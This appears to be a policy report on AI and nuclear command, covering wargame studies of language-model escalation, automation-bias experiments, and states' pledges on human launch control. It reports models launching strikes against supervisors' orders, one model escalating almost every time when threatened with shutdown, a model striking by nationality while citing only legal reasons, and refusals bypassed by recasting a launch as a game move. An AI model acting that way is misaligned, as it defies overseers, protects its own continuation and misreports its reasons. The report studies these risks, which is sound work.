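| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country until a fixed final turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Help a country win against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of answers, depending on scenario and language |
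| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a policy scenario | Under 2% of answers |

GPT-5.2 appears peaceful or extremely aggressive depending on the task, so each of these numbers mostly reflects the test rather than the model's general tendency to start a nuclear war.

### Objectives, training texts and Japanese

League and Dawson (2026), analysts at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, suspect that the aggression comes from the objectives the players receive. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The AI players at first set their own aims and could propose any move. They found ways out of the crisis, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, both sides abandoned their restraint and the crisis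 escalated to nuclear war.

They ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in that both the moves and the aims were free. They say they do not know which difference mattered. They propose running a single version of one model a few hundred times while changing one factor at a time, which would cost little and resolve much of the uncertainty.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training texts. The classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training texts. Less has been written about how to accept a defeat or stop a nuclear war after it has begun.

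This explanation is plausible, and it fits the models' refusal to make concessions in Payne's games. But training texts alone can't explain why Red and Blue were peaceful until one of them received an objective. A model may well have learned both restraint and coercion from its texts, and the prompt may determine which it uses.

Touchent's results fit that idea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs when Alpha was certain to win anyway, and in none of the Japanese runs. In a separate test, he kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often included moral costs that the prompt had not mentioned. Merely telling the model to reason in English seems to have raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent.

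Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered when he presented the decision as a move in a game. A military contractor who relied on such refusals as a safeguard could lose that safeguard by rewording the prompt.

Prompts can also make a model more cautious. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes that required little expertise showed promise in reducing escalation. The test used one small model without safety training, so it is only modest evidence that the problem can be fixed.

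### The models of late 2026

Newer models have since replaced all those used in these experiments. The Claude model Payne tested dates from May 2025. None of the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5, the models behind the unsanctioned attacks in AISI's tests. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices in simulations, and some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. The most advanced models in that study, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, are also old now.

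Public tests of late-2026 models are scarce and informal. In November the writer Samuel Fitoussi published tests of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and versions of Grok and Mistral, on his blog (Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*). In one scenario, an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 citizens of the model's country, and destroying it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy was Iran, 13 when it was France and none when it was the United States.

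Fitoussi then had Claude play both sides. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. It explained its decisions by citing proportionality and the laws of war, and did not mention nationality. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

In another scenario, each of the five models managed a minor naval incident and de-escalated every time. Fitoussi then added a sentence saying that parliament would permanently shut the model down if it de-escalated again. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs with that sentence, and kept escalating when he raised the resulting risk of war to 60 percent. The other four models almost never escalated.

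Fitoussi also ran a nuclear game, in which Mistral destroyed an opponent that had made no threat. But his rules scored a strike higher than peace whatever the other side did, so the game has the same problem as Payne's. His results on nationality and shutdown are more interesting, because he changed only the country names or a single sentence. They come from a blogger's experiment with a handful of scenarios, and other wordings might give different answers. Still, the difference between 10 of 12 and none of 12 is too large to attribute to chance.

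### The missing human players

No humans played Payne's game, so its results do not support the newsletter Import AI's (2026) summary that language models use nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenario. People might have done the same under rules that rewarded escalation. Comparing the models with historical leaders does not help much, because Kennedy and Khrushchev were not competing for points of territory.

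Wargames with human players have also ended in simulated nuclear war. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended with a nuclear exchange and a ruined world. The result shocked the participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. League and Dawson add that games push human players towards action in a way that real life does not.

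In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, the 2026 survey experiment on a war with Iran, about 30 percent of respondents chose a nuclear strike over continuing the ground war, far above the 2 percent ceiling in the benchmark. The comparison is rough because the respondents were not experts and had only two choices. It can't show that the models are safer, but it does show that a fair human baseline could easily reverse the headline finding.

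A proper test would give experienced officials the same briefings, options and scoring as the models, and enough games to measure how much the officials disagree with each other. Recruiting them is feasible, since CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games whose players had at least ten years of experience in national security. Jensen and colleagues also want expert answers to their scenarios. Researchers could also compare models with real disputes between 1945 and 2015, as *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) does for a simulated crisis over Greenland. However, none of those disputes led to a nuclear war between two nuclear powers.

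Even with a baseline, players in these games have nothing to lose. Payne suggests that leaders held back in 1962 partly because they were afraid, and that a model may not share that fear. Human players in a simulation aren't very afraid either. Repeating the game doesn't solve this problem. League and Dawson compare it to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.

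### What follows for fear and for hope

The simulations give some support to the fear that AI would escalate a crisis, but it is limited. Payne's 95 percent is not an estimate of what a model would do with real missiles. The models' instability is more worrying because it appeared in the benchmark without an aggressive role or a score to maximize. Their readiness to recommend nuclear threats is also more worrying. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) and most governments with nuclear weapons reject letting AI make the decision, but an AI adviser can do harm without any authority to launch.

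The escalation that did occur usually stopped short of all-out war. In simulations that RUSI ran and checked against tabletop exercises, nuclear strikes were also mostly limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining amid severe damage.

These experiments provide much less evidence about systems that retaliate automatically when preset conditions are met. Such a system would have to decide whether a radar track was real, and no model had to do that in any of the games. In the closest scenario, the players were told that the intelligence was credible. A developer could test this ability fairly directly by giving models the conflicting sensor reports from 1979 or 1983, disguised so that the models could not recall the answer.

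The argument that AI control would protect humanity requires an AI that stays calm under pressure, favours no country and judges consistently. On this evidence, current models fail each requirement at least some of the time. GPT-5.2 abandoned its restraint when it faced defeat by a deadline, and a president with incoming missiles faces both defeat and a deadline. Whether Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike depended on which country's civilians would die.

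The models also occasionally showed the judgement that supporters hope for. In the scenario with pressure to strike first, Claude Sonnet 4 suggested that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another game it recognised the same kind of escalating misunderstanding but still launched a nuclear campaign, so that rivals elsewhere would not think it weak.

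The evidence supports an AI veto somewhat more than an AI ruler. A veto would only require the AI to refuse, and every model in the benchmark refused nuclear use at least 98 percent of the time. A government would still need a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use, before relying on an AI veto. Matlin (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that wargames can't provide one. They can expose a model's failures, but passing them shows only that the model behaved well in those games.

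A model's restraint also depends on its opponent. When each model played against itself, GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. A government that chose the cautious model for its own forces could not control which model its rival used.

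## Whether human approval of a launch is real protection

People on opposing sides of this debate tend to agree that a person should have to approve any nuclear launch, and several governments have pledged to keep that requirement. But it protects against a false alarm only if the person would refuse to launch. If an officer would approve a launch after 99 percent of real warnings and 98 percent of false ones, replacing him with a machine that approved every launch would make almost no difference.

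### How approval becomes a formality

A president who knows only what an AI system reports, as in Lin's imagined chain from satellite data to recommendation, has no independent evidence for refusing to launch. Consulting others would not help much in the seven minutes Blair allows. The advisers on the call have seen the same assessment and would mostly repeat it, and a radar crew reached by telephone may not have detected anything yet.

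The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

Fear of blame can have the same effect. Suppose one warning in 200 is real. An officer who expects 200 times as much blame for ignoring a real attack as for passing on a false alarm is better off passing on every warning. He may also assume that someone higher up will catch a mistake, while the people higher up assume that he has already checked. Even Petrov, who was right, received a reprimand for not following protocol, according to Messmer. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research that found people blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction. That might restrain a president,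 whose order would kill millions. It probably does less to restrain a warning officer, because passing on a report hardly feels like a harmful act.

Commanders can also make approval a formality by policy. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, repeats a report by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members and was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that the soldiers had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, the commanders made the decision when they set those levels, before anyone had seen a particular name. That is close to preset launch on the five-step scale, except that a person still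 gives the final approval.

### Patriot crews and a Chinese ship

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a cascade of human and machine failures in which automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification went wrong and the units' established practice was to default to the automated settings. According to the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the Patriot crew's screen showed a radar-seeking missile heading for the battery. The crew queried the aircraft electronically, got no reply and fired. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider view of the airspace that other units had.

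Even a more careful crew might have fired, since everything on that screen supported firing. The actual crew also believed that waiting might kill them. A president trying to launch silo missiles before they were destroyed would be under similar pressure.

In a more recent test of human review, in the spring of 2026, people eventually caught the false report about a Chinese ship. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises the CNN investigation by Lillis and Cohen, the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product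 or a government system.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* points out that the analyst did not notice the mistake. Officials whom CNN does not name caught it when armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air. They looked into the report behind the plan and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and Keating notes that it is not known exactly how the officials discovered the error.

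Human review therefore worked, but only at the last opportunity, after the analyst and the commanders who began preparing the raid had accepted the claim. It worked because somebody went back to the underlying intelligence. There was time for that because cargo ships are slow, and a boarding party would have discovered the error anyway when it searched the hold, though perhaps after a confrontation with China. A president facing a missile warning has neither the time for such a review nor a later inspection that would reveal the error before a launch.

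One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. We also can't tell from this incident how often such checks succeed. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

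### Experiments on deference

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer.

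Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted their answer about half the time. If they rarely changed an answer the adviser agreed with, they gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people trust its advice more than no knowledge does. When the adviser was an AI, participants with the least background in AI changed their answer in 20 percent of rounds, compared with 25 percent for those with somewhat more and 16 percent for those with the most.

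These figures are weaker evidence of automation bias than they appear. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was sensible. When the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, people changed their answers more often on the human's advice than on the AI's. Much of what the experiment measured may be deference to any adviser who sounds qualified.

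Another survey experiment came closer to a launch decision by putting 113 people in a position like Petrov's. They worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 warning indicators in each and one minute and 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Some also saw an AI's risk assessment based on the same indicators. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended striking first.

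| What participants had seen | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| An AI that had been right in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| An AI that had been badly wrong in one of them | 9.1% |

The percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, so 11 people launched after reliable advice and three launched without any advice. About two-thirds of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, and nobody received the same advice from a human, so the difference could also reflect ordinary deference to an adviser. It is also reasonable to listen to an adviser that has been right four times out of four.

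That last point makes the result worrying for nuclear warning, because a good system would be right for years, not four times. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The 31 percent rate is above the 10 percent at which adding the machine makes accidental war more likely, on the earlier illustrative figures. But these participants were quick to launch even without advice, so the relative increase is probably the better guide. The AI multiplied launches by about three and a half, whereas the illustrative figures allowed for a hundredfold increase.

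### Too little trust

People can also distrust a machine when it is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

Soldiers in more recent experiments also leaned towards distrust. *Black Box Warfare*, a study cited by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, tested a close replica of an AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. A nuclear strike would cause the most collateral damage of all, so this is some reason to hope that a president would resist a machine's recommendation to launch.

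Whether it is safe for an officer to distrust the machine depends on what it reports. If it reports an attack, a sceptical officer is less likely to start a war by mistake but more likely to dismiss a real attack. If it correctly reports that there is no attack, a sceptical officer may fire anyway, as happened on the Vincennes. An AI that advises restraint, like the one Sankaran proposed, would help only if the people it advised were willing to believe it.

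Automation bias may also be weaker among people doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four with none. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. The four that found no evidence of bias all used experts on tasks that matched their work, and studies that did find it among such experts found much less of it. Warning officers have this kind of expertise, but a president who has never practised the decision has little of it, despite having an enormous stake in the decision.

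Training probably helps, though the best-known evidence for this is not the strongest. In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the comparison group. They changed 8.5 percent of answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, while the comparison group treated the two almost alike.

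But the cadets were also much better at the task, answering 77 percent of practice questions correctly against 52 percent, so they needed advice less. Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have shown that training caused the difference. The North Korea experiment is better evidence on this point despite its size, because it varied only what people had seen the AI do. After seeing the AI fail badly once in practice, people launched only as often as those with no AI.

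### Giving the approver grounds to refuse

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn human launch authority from a political principle into operational safeguards. One safeguard is evidence that the computer has not processed. Officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they could compare the display with direct sensor data. In December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, someone outside the ship also noticed the error, but too late. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning outside the ship came from a legal officer in the strike group, who saw that a supposed incoming missile was marked as friendly.

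A warning centre could deliberately provide an outside view by having a second team read the satellites and radars without seeing the AI's assessment and report separately to the president. Asking one person to form a view before seeing the AI's would take fewer people, but participants in the aircraft experiments formed their own view first and still changed many of their answers. Using a second AI instead might be no better. When GPT-4 played the officer in the North Korea experiment, it never launched without advice but launched in four of ten runs after the AI adviser recommended it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may be harder to sway. Agahi suggests a more promising job for AI, which is to look for unusual sensor readings that indicate faulty equipment.

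Displays could also show how uncertain an assessment is and where it came from. The report on the Chinese ship did neither, and its official format made it look more reliable than it was. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. An American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people probably resulted from outdated data. Palantir afterwards changed its Maven targeting system to re-check the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people familiar with the campaign blamed human error, but a check for outdated data is useful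 even when the error is human.

Displaying uncertainty has limits. The public in the aircraft task mostly ignored the information about testing, so a label may help only people trained to use it. A confidence score can also be badly wrong, as it was when NORAD's system reported the rising moon as a near-certain attack. It might be most honest to show a president how many past alarms were real, which is zero. That would discourage a rash launch, but it would equally discourage a launch in response to a real attack. Explanations reduced distrust of the AI in the Israeli experiments, which helps only when the AI is right.

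Messmer hopes that AI will give leaders more time by detecting and analysing threats faster. Extra minutes are most valuable if new evidence arrives during them. On Blair's timeline, ground radar data arrives soon after the president's first briefing, so delaying the decision even briefly could add a second, independent source. But faster analysis won't delay the decision if commanders use the saved minutes to launch sooner. NTI warns that AI could instead shorten the timeline so much that people have to rely on AI to keep up.

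Some nuclear decisions are not urgent. Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at STRATCOM, told the Nuclear Threat Initiative that sole presidential authority has little benefit when time is not critical, and that procedures could then require the president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council first. This would slow a first strike without affecting retaliation. It would also cover the decision in the North Korea experiment, where nobody had yet fired anything.

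Giving up launch on warning would do more than any of these changes to make approval meaningful, though it would risk losing some silo missiles. Leaders would wait for warheads to land before retaliating, so a false alarm wouldn't trigger a launch even if everyone on the call believed it. But a leader could still strike first because of false intelligence, so preventing a nuclear version of the Chinese ship incident would depend on somebody checking the report.

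NTI mainly proposes that every nuclear-armed state carry out fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons could be used by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authority. It wants these reviews to cover AI, and argues that older ones may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, such as that systems behave largely as designed and can be adequately tested. Reviewers could find out whether supposedly independent sources in a warning centre share a satellite feed or an AI model, which operators may not know. But a review can go out of date as soon as a contractor updates the model, and a government can ignore its findings.

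A review could also measure whether approval is a formality by planting convincing false alarms in exercises and counting how many crews refuse to approve a launch. The exercises would also give crews the kind of training that worked in the North Korea experiment. But the sample would be small. If 20 crews in a row refused, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The exercises would reveal little about how the president would decide unless the president took part. The planted alarms would have to stay off the live network to avoid a repeat of the 1979 scare.

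## Whether any state would hand over the decision

Automated retaliation can start a war only if a government builds it and switches it on. The strategist Peter W. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, thinks no government is likely to do that, now or later. His main reason is that using nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and people who reach high office seldom lack confidence in their own judgement. Singer can't imagine an elected leader deferring to an AI over a Supreme Court nomination, let alone a nuclear launch.

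Voters would object too. According to a figure Singer cites, only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", and he expects that merely proposing to automate a launch would end a politician's career. He thinks authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share such power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch.

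Singer adds that armed forces have little use for AI in this role. They want it to find hidden targets in changing surroundings, such as a drone launcher, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

That study is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it covered published requests, and a military probably wouldn't advertise a project this secret. Voters also can't punish leaders for a plan they have never heard of. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in secret, and American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave officers launch authority in some circumstances without telling the public. The argument that leaders love power too much to hand over the decision is much stronger, but it applies to some kinds of delegation better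 than others.

### What a leader gives up

A president would give up enormous power by letting AI start a nuclear war, but almost none by letting it retaliate after his death, when he couldn't use that power anyway. If the system waited for nuclear explosions and then for silence from the leadership, it would take no decision away from a living leader who could still communicate. It might also make killing that leader less attractive to an enemy.

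The rulers who guard their authority most closely could gain the most from handing over the decision. If only one person can order a launch, an enemy who kills that person may escape retaliation. The Chinese rule that Singer cites is therefore a reason to expect no delegation while the chairman is alive, but also a reason to arrange for retaliation after his death. Schwartz and Horowitz expect China's arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. A larger force that is harder to destroy would reduce the problem, but the surviving missiles would still need a launch order.

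A leader could let officers give the order to launch, but a ruler who fears a coup may not want a general to hold that authority and might trust a machine more. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim to have automated a launch would be more believable from an autocrat known to distrust the military. The ruler would still have to trust the engineers who maintained the machine.

North Korea is the hardest case for Singer's argument that highly controlling rulers won't delegate a nuclear launch to software. It has a small arsenal, no secure missile submarines and one ruler whose death could paralyse the state. A law it adopted in September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't mention AI, and "automatically" may describe standing orders to officers. Singer may therefore be right about software, but one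 of the world's most controlling governments has announced that a launch need not wait for its leader, so such rulers are apparently willing to delegate the decision in some form.

Besides the temptation to automate a threat when a war is going badly, Schwartz and Horowitz point to the speed of AI-assisted conventional war, which could make a government fear sudden defeat. Both motives arise in wartime, when a ruler who expects to lose power, and perhaps his life, has less reason to worry about public outcry. Former American officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* think Russia has more reason to automate than the United States does.

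Some leaders might also be glad to avoid making the decision. Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* (2026), an opinion piece, suggests that letting AI decide could offer them "a reprieve from the damning judgment of history". Like Singer's view, this is speculation about psychology. Historians would presumably also blame whoever put the AI in charge. But Reagan's horror at having six minutes to decide shows that a leader can value the power to launch and still dread using it.

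Having less time to decide could also motivate a state to hand the decision to AI. Singer warns in his essay that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut the time available from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. He concludes that governments should limit those weapons instead of worrying about AI launching missiles. Lowther and McGiffin drew the opposite conclusion from the same loss of time, and a frightened government might do so too.

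Singer is also predicting what nine governments and all their future leaders will do, so the overall risk may not be small even if each government is very unlikely to automate. Suppose, for illustration, that each nuclear state has a 1 in 500 chance per year of switching on an automatic system. Nine states over 30 years would have 270 such chances, and if these were independent, the probability of at least one such system would be 1 − 0.998^270, or about 42 percent. Singer might reply that the true figure is far below 1 in 500, which is probably right for Britain and France because they have submarines.

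### One reasonable step at a time

A state could also reach preset launch without any leader considering whether to hand over the decision. Suppose a warning centre installs software to remove false tracks. It works, so officers have it rate its confidence in each alarm. Finding the right page of a war plan takes time, so the president's staff then connect the rating to a list of responses, and the software puts the best match at the top. After an exercise in which the president was unreachable for six minutes, somebody proposes that the top response should take effect if nobody answers. Only this proposal would give the software launch authority, and the equipment to carry it out would already exist.

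The United States has taken early steps toward a handover. In October 2024, the commander of US nuclear forces described the advantages advanced AI could bring. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that by March 2026 his successor called AI "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, adds that some advocates want automation to help commanders, including the president, select options. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable, and to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

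The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) warns that fear of falling behind could drive the five oldest nuclear powers into a race to integrate AI. The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, thinks that the United States, Russia and China are already rapidly adding AI to their nuclear infrastructure. That is hard to reconcile with Scharre and Depp's finding that nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon, and there is little evidence about Russia and China.

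Rivalry explains the early steps towards automation better than the last one. If China detects missiles faster, American officers have reason to want the same, but the United States would gain little by copying an automated Chinese launch system, since American submarines could still retaliate on a human order. Gradual movement towards using AI for sorting and advice therefore seems likely, while handing over the launch decision probably requires a crisis or an unusually vulnerable government. But the early steps make that final step easier, and a government in a crisis could take it in days.

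### What the nuclear states have promised

Official commitments are the main barrier to that final step. The Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their wording.

| State | Occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
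| United States, United Kingdom, France | Joint paper for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) review, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States, China | Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" |
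| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| United States | NPT report, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| Russia | NPT report, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) |
| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

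The factsheet lists no commitment from North Korea or Israel. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it can't easily promise how it would use them.

None of these statements is a treaty, but the United States also has a law. Section 1638 of its defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. The law is firmer than a speech, and it survived a change of administration. But "should not" is mild language for a statute, and a later Congress could repeal the section.

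The UN General Assembly passed a resolution specifically on AI in nuclear command in late 2025, though not by consensus. The resolution is only a recommendation, so even the states that voted for it took on no legal duty. In June 2026, following a separate resolution of December 2025, governments and nongovernmental organisations held the first meeting under UN auspices on military AI in general, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

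### Whether Russia has made a pledge

Russia is the hardest of these states to classify. Jensen and colleagues count it among the seven of nine nuclear states that have committed to human control, but it is Schwartz and Horowitz's main example of a state that might automate. They mention only an informal agreement between Washington and Beijing.

Part of the difference is due to timing. OODA Loop's *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (2024) reports that in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments. China did so that November, jointly with the United States. In December, Russia told the United Nations that it considered human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but it was referring to weapons in general. It also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful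 human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. An account written then could fairly have said that Russia had made no pledge specific to nuclear weapons.

Russia's NPT report changed that only somewhat. In it, Russia describes its current practice, under what it calls strict oversight by the top leadership, but doesn't promise to continue it or explain what makes a human role "decisive". The role of Perimeter's three duty officers would probably qualify as decisive. Jensen and colleagues are right that seven states have endorsed human control "in some form", but "committed" is too strong for the Russian statement.

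### The Shenzhen understanding

The United States and China went a little further in 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

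This agreement covers more kinds of force than the 2024 understanding, and a nuclear strike is a major military operation. But Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, and requiring humans to be "involved" in a launch is weaker than requiring them to control it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

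On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). It did not mention AI or set a timetable, and Putin said it had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The dialogue would be an obvious place to ask Russia for a clearer commitment.

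### What the wording allows

None of these statements rules out advice from AI, even advice that might be hard to refuse. The Arms Control Association, in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

States' commitments to human control cover warning less clearly than launch decisions. The Biden–Xi wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although some specialists describe it more broadly. Shanahan (2025), for example, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites it as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must not replace human judgement in authorizing or executing a launch. The American, British and French wording of 2022 extends to actions critical to "informing" a decision. It therefore requires a person to take part in assessing an alarm, but an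 officer who glanced at a confidence score and passed it on would meet that requirement.

Preset launch is the most important gap. Suppose that in January a president approves a rule to retaliate if nuclear weapons explode on five cities and nobody can reach the leadership for half an hour. In June a machine finds that these conditions hold and launches. A defender could say that a human controlled the decision, because the president made it in January. A critic would answer that the real decision was the machine's judgement in June. Neither the Biden–Xi wording nor Britain's promise of "human political control" settles this. An American commission on AI proposed a clearer formula in 2021, that "only human beings can authorize" nuclear use, but it doesn't specify when they must do so either.

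The American wording is somewhat stricter because it also requires a person to take part in executing the decision. A machine that fired missiles directly would violate it. But a machine could send a valid launch order to human crews, who would check the codes and turn their keys. The state could then say that humans carried out the final step, even though no living person had judged whether to retaliate.

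Governments could close this gap by agreeing that a person must approve each launch after the attack has begun, but they are far from such an agreement. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds no shared understanding of "human in the loop" or "human control". According to the Arms Control Association's factsheet, the major nuclear states aren't discussing how to implement or enforce the principle. Some may prefer to leave it undefined, because a precise rule would force them to reveal, or give up, their plans for what happens if the leadership dies.

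### Inspecting software

Even a precise rule would be hard to verify. States can count each other's missile silos in satellite images and send inspectors to count the warheads on a missile. But a launch network that requires human approval could use the same computers, radios and bunkers as one that doesn't, and differ by only a few lines of code. Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system, for example, would have a manual mode and an automatic one, so a president could break a pledge by changing a setting.

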